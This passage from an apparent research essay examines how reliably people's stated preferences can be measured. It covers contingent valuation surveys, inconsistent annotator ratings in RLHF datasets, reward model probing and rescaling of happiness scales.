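| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered roughly the same amount for whichever service they were asked about first, however broad it was. They offered $123 for rescue equipment on its own, but only $14 when it was part of a service that was itself part of a broader one. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that the choice of cause made little difference.

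Richard Carson, an economist who has designed many such surveys, disputes this reading in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He points out that people had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, so the first comparison may not involve a part and a whole. In the other comparison, the broader service did get the higher median, $50 against $25. He also considers the drop from $123 to $14 consistent with economic theory, because someone who has already paid for other public services has less money left and may have less need for one more.

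The drop can be too large for that explanation to be convincing. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, cite a survey in which people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When people first offered an amount for environmental programs in general and then divided it up, they assigned 29 cents to the same protection. Few households are so short of money that an earlier pledge to the environment would reduce their offer this much.

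Carson has a stronger criticism of an earlier, much-cited result. Kahneman had claimed that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area of the province. Nobody had published a statistical test of the claim, and when Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph, the figure for the whole province was 50% higher. That is more than a slight increase, but still a small one for such a large difference in area.

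### Explanations that make the answer a mistake

Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who name a sum in these surveys are expressing an attitude, using dollars to show how strongly they feel about the problem.

In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed 1,441 museum visitors brief headlines about problems such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Each visitor responded on one of four scales: willingness to pay, political support, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four scales produced similar rankings of the 37 problems, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. In a later study, people judged companies that had injured customers, and their ratings of how outrageous each company's behaviour was gave nearly the same ranking as the punitive damages people would award.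 Someone who sets damages isn't buying anything, so a theory of consumer choice can't explain why the dollar amounts follow the ratings.

According to this account, people form their attitude by imagining a typical case, such as an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. They feel just as bad about that bird whether the question is about 2,000 birds or 200,000. People judge past pain in a similar way. They mostly ignore how long it lasted, and adding a milder period of pain to the end of an episode can make the whole episode seem less bad.

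The theory predicts that size will have little influence unless something draws attention to it, in which case people will treat it as one more feature of the problem. In unpublished experiments, Kahneman and Ritov varied both the popularity of a species and how far its population had fallen. A larger decline raised people's answers, but by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people were valuing the animals themselves, a larger decline should have mattered more for the species they cared more about.

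Another possibility is that people want to take the number into account but cannot tell whether it is large. Like the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionary, a number of birds is hard to judge without a comparison. The questionnaire did provide one, describing the three amounts as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, but all of these sound small. If this explanation is right, people should respond more to the amount when they see several together, and Carson reports that they almost always do.

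Critics of contingent valuation reply that people who see several amounts in a row may raise their offer each time just to appear consistent. Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued three successive rises in the water level. They valued the third much less than either of the others because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers, so they were evidently thinking about the consequences.

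On either explanation, the answer does not measure the value of the stated number of birds. A person may report their feelings about a dying bird quite accurately, but a planner can't use that report to choose between saving 2,000 birds in one place and 200,000 in another.

### Explanations that make the answer a real preference

People may get satisfaction from giving itself, which economists call a warm glow. If they would really pay $80 for that satisfaction, many economists would count it as a preference like any other. But a government or an AI system that saved the birds without asking anyone for money would not provide that satisfaction, so the $80 would overstate how much people benefited.

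The warm-glow explanation predicts that people will offer similar amounts for any cause that feels equally worthy. It has trouble explaining why people also neglect size when buying goods for their own use, where they have no good deed to feel good about. Bishop (2018) notes that people value a part and a whole of such goods inconsistently, even in experiments with real purchases. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments, and the results generally did not fit the warm-glow explanation.

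Their results did not fit an explanation based on limited budgets either. That explanation holds that people have committed most of their income to rent, food and other regular expenses, so they quickly reach the most they can spare for a new cause. Their answer then correctly states what they would pay but stops rising with the value of the outcome. If this were right, people with more money should respond more strongly to size. Kahneman and colleagues find the explanation implausible because the sums are so small, and a person who can spare $80 for birds can often spare $100.

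Additional units may also be worth less than the first ones. Panda researchers found that people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for another hectare once there were 200. This could be reasonable if a small reserve is enough to keep the pandas alive.

Diminishing value explains the bird answers poorly. If people value 2,000 birds at $80 and 200,000 at $88, the first 2,000 are worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 about 0.004 cents each, a thousandfold drop. Yet 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so millions would survive in every version. It's hard to see why the first few thousand rescues should matter so much more than the rest, as they might if those birds were the last of their species. Diminishing value should also produce equally flat answers when people see all the amounts together, but those answers usually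 aren't as flat. Kahneman and colleagues add that, if the explanation were right, polluters could satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes by cleaning up a few of them.

In some surveys, people sensibly value a different outcome from the one the researcher intended. Carson describes a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe that anyone could save them all. He also gives the example of a habitat with five endangered species. If a survey says that buying the habitat will protect two of them, people may realise that this would also protect the other three, and offer as much as they would for all five.

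People can also prefer a smaller outcome to a larger one. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, asked property owners in northern Wisconsin about having 300 or 800 wolves in the region, which had about 200 at the time. A person could welcome 300 wolves but object to 800, or care more about a chain of lakes they know well than about the 2,300 lakes of the surrounding counties. If such a person offers less for the larger good, their answer may reflect a real preference.

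### The case for better surveys

Carson accepts that the bird survey is evidence of scope insensitivity, but argues that careful researchers can usually avoid it. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more for a larger good, including 19 about goods that people value largely without using them. By his count, only a handful of studies clearly failed to show this difference. These tended to have small samples or poor descriptions, or to survey people by telephone or in shopping malls, where they have little reason to concentrate. Two of the studies that showed the difference most clearly used long in-person interviews and extensive visual aids.

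He has more direct evidence that survey design matters. In a pilot survey about toxic substances in fish, people offered no more for a complete information program than for a partial one. After the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand, people offered more for the complete program. Researchers studying air pollution had the same experience.

Carson also shows that some failures to find an effect of size depend on how the answers are analyzed. David Schkade and John Payne repeated the bird survey with an interviewer in the room while 87 people thought aloud. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122, and they found no significant difference. But their test ignored the order of the three numbers of birds, and a few enormous answers distorted the averages. Without the six largest, the averages were $38, $45 and $61. Carson found a significant increase when he used a test that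 took the order into account.

A survey of wilderness protection in the western United States gave a similar result. The original researchers reported that the amounts people offered for three areas did not depend on the size of the areas, but Carson and Nicholas Flores found that the amounts did depend on size once the analysis used acreage. People also offered $79 to protect all 57 areas and $29 to protect one area with about a tenth of the land.

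This is good evidence that people don't always ignore quantity, but weaker evidence that they respond to it enough. Carson's test requires only that the larger good receive a statistically significant increase, and with a large enough sample even a tiny increase would pass. Some studies may also pass for the wrong reason. In one that Carson singles out, people offered more to restore two bird species and two fish species in southern California than to restore the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues object that the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, while the fish were obscure, so people may have been responding to the eagle more than to the number of species.

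Heberlein and colleagues count the studies in Carson's review differently, finding four failures and two mixed results among 22. They think even a few exceptions are troubling, as they would be for the theory of gravity. Poor survey methods can't be the whole explanation, since at least one telephone survey has passed the test.

### Four oil spills in Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, tested several of these explanations with a survey about the Lofoten islands in Arctic Norway. The survey was carefully prepared, using focus groups and expert reviews. The 1,400 participants, from a national online panel, read that a shipping accident would cause an oil spill within ten years unless the government took new measures. A map and a table showed the damage, which ranged from 5 kilometres of polluted shoreline for the small spill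 to 400 kilometres for the very large one. Each person considered one of four spills and said whether they would accept a particular tax increase to prevent it.

Estimated willingness to pay rose with the size of the spill, from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 for the larger ones. The difference between the smallest and the largest was statistically significant, but a test across all four sizes was not. People would therefore pay 72% more to prevent 80 times as much polluted shoreline, which gives an elasticity of 0.12.

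Doubts about the scenario explained part of the weak response. The survey described the spill as certain, but respondents on average gave the small spill a 54% chance of happening and the very large one 27%. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for these beliefs, the estimates ranged from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner and the elasticity rose to 0.19. Limited budgets did not seem to matter, because better-off households were no more sensitive to size. Adjusting for warm glow increased the gap between the smallest and largest spills but did not improve the results of the statistical tests.

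The main estimates depend on choices in the analysis. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded a quarter of the participants because of the reasons they gave for their answers. When these participants were included, the amount people would pay responded less to the size of the spill. A method that makes fewer assumptions about how values vary between people gave 1,141, 1,138, 1,124 and 1,327 kroner for the four spill sizes, from small to very large. By these estimates, people would pay no more to prevent a large spill than a small one, and only 16% more to prevent a very large one. The elasticity is about 0.03, close to that of the bird survey.

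Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that the weak response may be a real preference. Norwegians regard Lofoten as exceptional, and for many of them any serious spill might ruin it.

### How much response is enough

Economic theory provides little basis for deciding how much answers should respond to the size of an outcome. It implies that people who want more of a good should offer at least as much for a larger amount, but not how much more. Eric Amiran and Daniel Hagen showed in 2010 that ordinary, well-behaved preferences can produce any elasticity between 0 and 1. Some economists therefore accept any elasticity significantly above zero, while others have suggested minimums of 0.2 or 0.5.

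| Survey | Amount multiplied by | Stated value multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Birds, with an interviewer, without the six largest answers | 100 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Norwegian oil spills, main estimate | 80 | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| Wilderness, one area and all 57 | about 10 | 2.8 | 0.44 |

Lopes and Kipperberg consider 0.2 adequate and report 0.27 for their main estimate, where the table has 0.12. The figures differ because their formula divides each change by the average of the two values. No increase in quantity can count as more than 2 this way, so an eightyfold increase counts as only 1.95 and the elasticity comes out higher. To reach 0.2, people would have to pay about 1.5 times as much to prevent the largest spill as the smallest on their formula, but 2.4 times as much on the logarithmic formula, so a minimum elasticity means little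 unless everyone calculates it the same way.

The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter test that does not need a minimum. The amount people offer for two goods together should equal the amount they offer for one plus the amount they would offer for the other if they already had the first. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that any survey of this kind will reliably pass. Carson replies that the test depends on strong assumptions about people's preferences, which are unlikely to hold for most environmental goods.

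The dispute over contingent valuation has never been settled. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012. He argued that people make up their answers on the spot, that they still neglect scope, and that having no number is better than having one from contingent valuation. He preferred to rely on experts. Carson defended the surveys as a practical alternative when there are no prices, and Timothy Haab and colleagues replied in 2013 that there were no grounds for dismissing the method while the debate continued. By then researchers had produced thousands of these surveys, and governments were using them routinely.

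Passing a scope test is not enough for value specification. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, the price per unit falls tenfold when the amount rises a hundredfold. A system that multiplies a fixed price by a quantity will therefore be wrong whenever the quantity is far from the one in the survey. A developer can reduce the error by asking about several amounts across the range that matters and fitting a curve to the answers. But if the curve is flat because people pictured a single bird when asked about 200,000, a system that learns from it will give almost no weight to the other 199,999.

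### Small risks to health

Reductions in the risk of death provide a clearer test, because here the theory predicts how much more people should pay for a larger reduction. Someone who maximises expected utility should pay almost exactly twice as much to cut their annual risk of death by 2 in 100,000 as to cut it by 1 in 100,000, provided the payment is small compared with their income. Diminishing value does not justify a weaker response, since each reduction of 1 in 100,000 has the same chance of saving the same life.

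James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys of this kind in 1999 and found that willingness to pay usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk, if at all. In one example from Kahneman and colleagues, British respondents offered only 29% more for a road safety program that would prevent three times as many injuries, an elasticity of 0.23. In their second example, an American survey about drinking water, the risk of death increased by a factor of about 600 and the average offer rose from $3.78 to $15.23, an elasticity of 0.22.

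The low offers in the water survey more likely came from people's trouble judging such small probabilities, which they rarely meet in daily life, than from tight budgets. Many households could not easily have afforded a proportional offer of about $2,300, but most could have afforded far more than $15.

Governments use answers like these to decide how much to spend on safety. They divide the average amount people say they would pay by the reduction in risk to get the value of preventing one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, preventing one death is worth $5 million to them. In the water survey, the same calculation gives a value about 150 times as high for the smaller risk as for the larger one. Depending on which value it used, a regulator could cite the public's preferences to approve very expensive filters or to reject cheap ones.

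## How stable people's judgments of AI outputs are

People's judgments of AI outputs could be more stable than their answers to surveys about birds or drinking water, because annotators can read the whole output while survey respondents have to imagine the outcome. The simplest test is to show someone the same output again later and compare the two ratings. Developers rarely pay for the same judgment twice, so most RLHF datasets can't be used for this test. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that contain repeated or very similar items.

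### Two ratings from the same person

In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of conversations that about 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants scored the models' answers out of 100. PluriHarms, which appeared in 2026, contains 150 prompts, many of them on the border between harmless and dangerous. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful the prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

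To find comparable items, Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. They required at least 0.9 in PRISM, where some people had sent the same message more than once, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated a prompt twice. They called a person's two ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

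By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One person in PRISM wrote "Hello" on three occasions, received the same friendly reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request for essentially the same thing in different technical terms.

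### What the percentages count

Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person sent the same prompt twice but received different responses, and scoring different responses differently is not a contradiction. Only 65 of the pairs had identical responses, and in 44 of these the same model produced both.

The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported average difference across all the pairs is 23.7 points. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average, yet the 44 exact repeats differ by only 35. A robustness check on a much larger set of pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, which is more consistent with the average. A test of stability needs the share of exact repeats that conflict, which none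 of these figures provides.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in a way that should matter, such as how graphic a description of cruelty the prompt asked for. The paper's appendix defines an annotator as consistent on these four if they rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. Annotators did so 106 times, but all 106 are included in the count of 240 inconsistencies. So in about 44% of the counted inconsistencies, people made a distinction that the researchers expected.

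The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The share more than 30 points apart was 24% for the reactor prompts and 22% for two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives. Most people rated the bank questions close to 0, so their two ratings had little room to differ. The equivalence of the prompts in each pair was also a single researcher's judgment.

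Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of equivalent prompts. Two people (about 13%) scored the prompts in at least one pair 15 or more points apart. Wording had a statistically significant effect for one of the two pairs. The survey is too small to show how common such effects are.

### Non-attitudes and other kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them about the same political issues again. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on these issues and had answered anyway. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers to a survey. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce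 the same instability in people with settled opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response, and classified the 44 exact repeats from PRISM accordingly:

| Kind of response | What produces it | Typical sign | Suggested treatment | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference | Very different scores for the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
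| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment from whatever comes to mind | Scores that change with equivalent wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | Scores that make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Similar scores across times and wordings | Train on it | 1 |

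The greeting is an example of a non-attitude. In an example of a constructed preference, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time. In an example of a measurement artifact, someone gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

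All 44 cases were repeats over time, so the researchers could not separate the categories by the pattern of scores alone. They relied heavily on the content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or writing tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this split as support for their categories, but it mostly follows from how they assigned them. The greeting's scores may also have differed because PRISM participants often scored several models' answers side by side. A participant could give the same reply 100 next to a clumsy one and 50 next to a warmer one.

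They argue that unstable answers are especially common for the value judgments that matter most to AI developers, but their 44 cases don't show this. Only four concerned contested values, while 26 concerned small talk or facts. The counts also don't show which judgments are least stable, because people may repeat greetings more often than political questions.

### Consistent annotators were stricter

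Unstable ratings would matter less if the errors cancelled out when developers averaged many people's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, using a measure of each PluriHarms annotator's inconsistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme, they then calculated

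inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random selection of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random mixture of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Inconsistency and harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65 across annotators. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority vote whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the decision for 18.6% of prompts.

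This filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. The detailed results also show a smaller effect than reported. Of the 150 prompts, the decision changed for 17 (about 11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Adding the two counts gives roughly the reported figure.

A larger problem is that the ratio compares ratings of different prompts. Prompts about self-harm can range from a worried question to a request for instructions. An annotator who carefully distinguishes between them gets a higher inconsistency ratio than one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm. Strictness can also make people look consistent, because someone who rates nearly every prompt on a serious theme close to 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the annotator's own overall variance only partly corrects for this, since the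 same person may give low ratings to milder themes. The correlation may therefore reflect how people use the scale more than whether careless people are lenient.

The results show that small panels are sensitive to who is on them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering improves a reward model is still an open question. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't choose consistent annotators in advance and would have to measure consistency directly. That need not be expensive, since repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. Repeats would identify people who answer at random, but could not distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

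### Moral choices on different days

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time. Their answers were less stable when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

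People therefore gave the same answer most of the time, which is good evidence that they have some moral preferences about kidney allocation. But an allocation system that learned from a single session would record some choices that the same person would have reversed on another day, and treat them as equally reliable. These errors would be concentrated in difficult cases, where the system's advice would matter most.

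A stable answer can still misrepresent what someone wants if the question leaves out the option they prefer. The Moral Machine website asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to favour the young over the old and, less strongly, people of high social status over people of low status.

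Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that every scenario on the Moral Machine website forced a choice between two groups, so visitors could not say that the car should ignore age and status. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating people equally, most participants chose it for features like these. Someone who always saved the child on the website would pass any test of consistency, yet might still want the car to follow a rule that ignores age.

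One argument for forced choices is that a real crash may allow only two outcomes, but the car could still follow a rule such as staying in its lane, whoever is in front of it. Another is that people may endorse equality as a principle but abandon it when they face a particular child and a particular pensioner. If so, forced choices record people's reactions to cases while the other format records their views about policy, and a developer has to decide which should govern the car. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected distinctions by age.

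### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Extended versions of the Bradley–Terry model can allow for unreliable answers by giving each annotator or item its own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. In their view, a non-attitude contains no information about values at any noise level, while a constructed preference contains some, provided the wording stays fixed. They add that standard noise models cope poorly with errors that all go in the same direction, although their evidence of such errors has the problems described above.

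Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a more general reason for doubt. In his model, the log-odds that an annotator chooses output A over output B are

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β represents how much attention that difference receives, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the more fluent answer. If η is zero, people choose A 55% of the time both when the answers are nearly tied (Δ = 0.2, β = 1) and when they mostly overlook a large difference (Δ = 4, β = 0.05), as they might with an error in a drug dose.

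More votes can't resolve this ambiguity. Xing proves that for any values assigned to the outputs, some set of default tendencies makes those values fit the observed choices exactly. The results of a richer noise model therefore depend partly on assumptions about attention and defaults that the comparisons can't test.

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most people are right about each pair. Suppose output A is better than B, and B is better than C. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see beside B but hard to see beside A. With equal numbers of each comparison, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on them will give B the highest score.

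Developers could also record how long people take to decide. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, more than a single choice did, which gave almost none. Response times could help to identify comparisons that annotators find hard, but they may not help with flaws that annotators miss, because someone who doesn't notice an error may decide quickly.

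### Weighting labels by estimated rationality

Horter and colleagues get the additional evidence from a language model. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A formula turns this probability into a weight for that choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The parameter θ is the probability of bias at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 20% probability gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. The weight multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a choice with a weight near 0 has hardly any effect on the reward model. The weight is set for each choice rather than each annotator, so an annotator who avoids a common mistake keeps their full influence.

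The researchers tested the method on questions that have a correct answer and tend to provoke biased thinking. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before training, less than 2% after being trained on these labels in the usual way, and 67.6% after being trained with the weights. For types of bias that the judging model recognised less than 55% of the time, the weights improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

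These results show that the method can recover correct answers when another model can recognise the errors. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because no real annotators took part and a decision about who should get a kidney has no known correct answer to check against. When the judge discounts three quarters of the labels, the objective depends more on the judge than on the annotators. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for mistakes about probability but much weaker for framing effects, because researchers disagree about whether these are mistakes.

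### Asking the question the algorithm assumes

Developers can change how they ask instead of correcting the answers afterwards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's assumptions. Their participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle took on a grid, where each path earned or lost points.

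The most common assumption in RLHF is that people prefer the path that collects more points, called partial return. Another is that people prefer the path with less regret, meaning its decisions are closer to the best available. Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 at its destination. On one path, it picks up a coin while driving away from the destination. On another, equally long, it drives straight towards the destination but the path ends before it arrives. The path with the coin has the higher partial return, and the direct path has less regret. The question "Which path do you prefer?" does not specify whether to judge by partial return or by regret.

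Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants how the points worked, then tried three ways of influencing their choices. Showing people each path's partial return or regret moved their choices towards whichever quantity they saw. Training people to calculate one of the quantities also worked. In a new game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was more tiring to calculate. Changing only the question also moved choices towards the intended assumption, but the effect was weaker and was statistically significant only for some combinations of assumption and task.

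A clearer question can improve measurement. If annotators judge the quality of decisions but the algorithm treats their choices as judgments about points, it will learn the wrong thing even when they answer honestly. In this experiment, the researchers could check for improvement because they had set the points themselves. When people saw one of the quantities, the algorithm usually learned a reward function that led to near-optimal driving more often than it did from the control group's choices.

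But people trained to use partial return made choices that matched the assumption more closely, yet the algorithm learned comparatively poor reward functions from them, so a better fit does not prove a better measurement. The researchers could also train people towards either of two conflicting assumptions, so agreement with an assumption after training is not evidence that it was right. Annotators judging political neutrality or emotional support have no table of points to check against. Developers would need another test, such as whether trained annotators' answers predict which responses people are still satisfied with later. The findings also have limited direct relevance to chatbots for now, because the two assumptions mostly coincide when people judge single answers instead of long sequences of actions.

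### "Best" and "worst" in reward models

The wording of a prompt also affects reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Each model's vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of text). The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the best thing ever in one word, then did the same for the worst thing ever.

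Many tokens scored badly as answers to both the "best" and the "worst" question, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". The ranking for "worst" was therefore not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best". Some of this makes sense, since a fragment of computer code is a poor answer to either question, and an evasive answer suits both equally well.

The change in sensitivity is more important. When the question asked for the best thing, scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, this pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the models individually. People behave similarly. When one holiday has many attractions and many drawbacks and another is plainer, they tend to pick the first both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel.

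Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which response is better may leave reward models relatively insensitive to differences among bad responses, a weakness in a system meant to prevent harm. This remains a hypothesis because their experiment varied the question that the reward models scored, not the question that annotators answered. A direct test would ask some annotators which response is worse, train a separate reward model on their answers, and compare how well the two models distinguish mildly harmful responses from severely harmful ones.

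## Whether the same score means the same thing for two people

Two annotators can each give stable ratings and still use the scale differently. One may give a 6 out of 7 to any answer without mistakes, while the other gives a 6 only to answers they would send to a friend. Averaging their scores treats every 6 as the same amount of approval. Most research on this assumption concerns surveys of happiness and life satisfaction, because economists average those scores to compare countries, policies and groups of people.

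### Three properties of a reporting function

Suppose person i has an inner state sᵢ, such as how satisfied they are with their life, and reports a score rᵢ. Their reporting function gᵢ connects the two:

rᵢ = gᵢ(sᵢ)

Researchers who use the scores rely on up to three properties of this function. It is increasing if a better state never gets a lower score. It is linear if equal steps on the scale stand for equal steps in the state. It would not be linear if someone used the numbers like the Richter scale, with each extra point standing for ten times as much happiness. It is common if everyone has the same function, so that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

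The philosopher Michael Plant compares a rating scale to a measuring stick in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024). The stick is bent if the function relating a person's happiness to their score isn't linear, and people have sticks of different lengths if the function differs between them. A researcher with a bent stick can still tell whether someone is happier this year than last, but can't compare the size of this year's improvement with last year's. Adding scores across people requires the function to be linear and the same for everyone.

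### How rescaling can reverse an average

Even if everyone has the same reporting function, its shape can determine which of two groups has the higher average. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) makes this argument about surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Each answer covers a range of inner states, and the survey doesn't show how wide the ranges are or where people fall within them. Any stretching of the underlying scale that keeps people in the same order fits the answers equally well.

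The ranking of two groups' average happiness stays the same under every such stretching only if, at every level of happiness, the happier group has at least as large a share of its members above that level. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

Answers in three categories can establish dominance only in extreme cases. Without further assumptions, group A is certainly happier than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. The last condition is needed because everyone in B's middle category might be almost "very happy", while everyone in A's middle category might be barely "pretty happy". Bond and Lang found no pair of groups in their data that met these conditions.

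Economists usually get further by assuming that happiness has a normal, bell-shaped distribution in each group. The three shares then determine each group's mean and standard deviation. But the ranking still depends on the scale. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A has the higher average, but B has more people at both extremes:

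| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share below −2 | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Share above 2 | 3.6% | 9.1% |

Now replace every value x with exp(x). Nobody changes places, because a higher x always gives a higher exp(x), but the steps at the top become much larger than those at the bottom. The step from 2 to 3 becomes a step from 7.4 to 20.1, while the step from −3 to −2 becomes a step from 0.05 to 0.14. If x has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(x) is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the new averages are:

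Group A: exp(0.2 + 1²/2) = exp(0.7) ≈ 2.0

Group B: exp(0 + 1.5²/2) = exp(1.125) ≈ 3.1

B now has the higher average, because its very happy members count for more. A gentler stretch would also work, since exp(c × x) puts B ahead for any c above 0.32. If the more varied group had started with the higher mean, a researcher could reverse the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale instead, using −exp(−c × x).

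Bond and Lang prove that such a reversal is always possible unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal, which no sample can establish. The order of the medians doesn't change, because A's middle person is happier than B's on any scale. But an objective that adds up benefits depends on averages, and the median stays the same however much the happiest tenth of people gain.

Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and could reverse them all. They don't conclude that happiness surveys are uninformative. School test scores have the same problem but still predict wages. The problem also arises when a developer compares two chatbots by their average ratings. If one chatbot gets mostly middling scores and the other gets many very high and very low ones, the size of the steps at the ends of the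 scale can decide which chatbot wins.

### How extreme the rescaling must be

*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) gives a simple test of whether assigning different numbers to the answers could reverse a result. A researcher splits the scale at each possible point and compares the share of each group above the split. If the same group has the larger share every time, the groups' ranking stays the same under any numbering that gives higher answers higher numbers. If a reversal is possible but requires people to use the scale in a bizarre way, it is not much of a threat.

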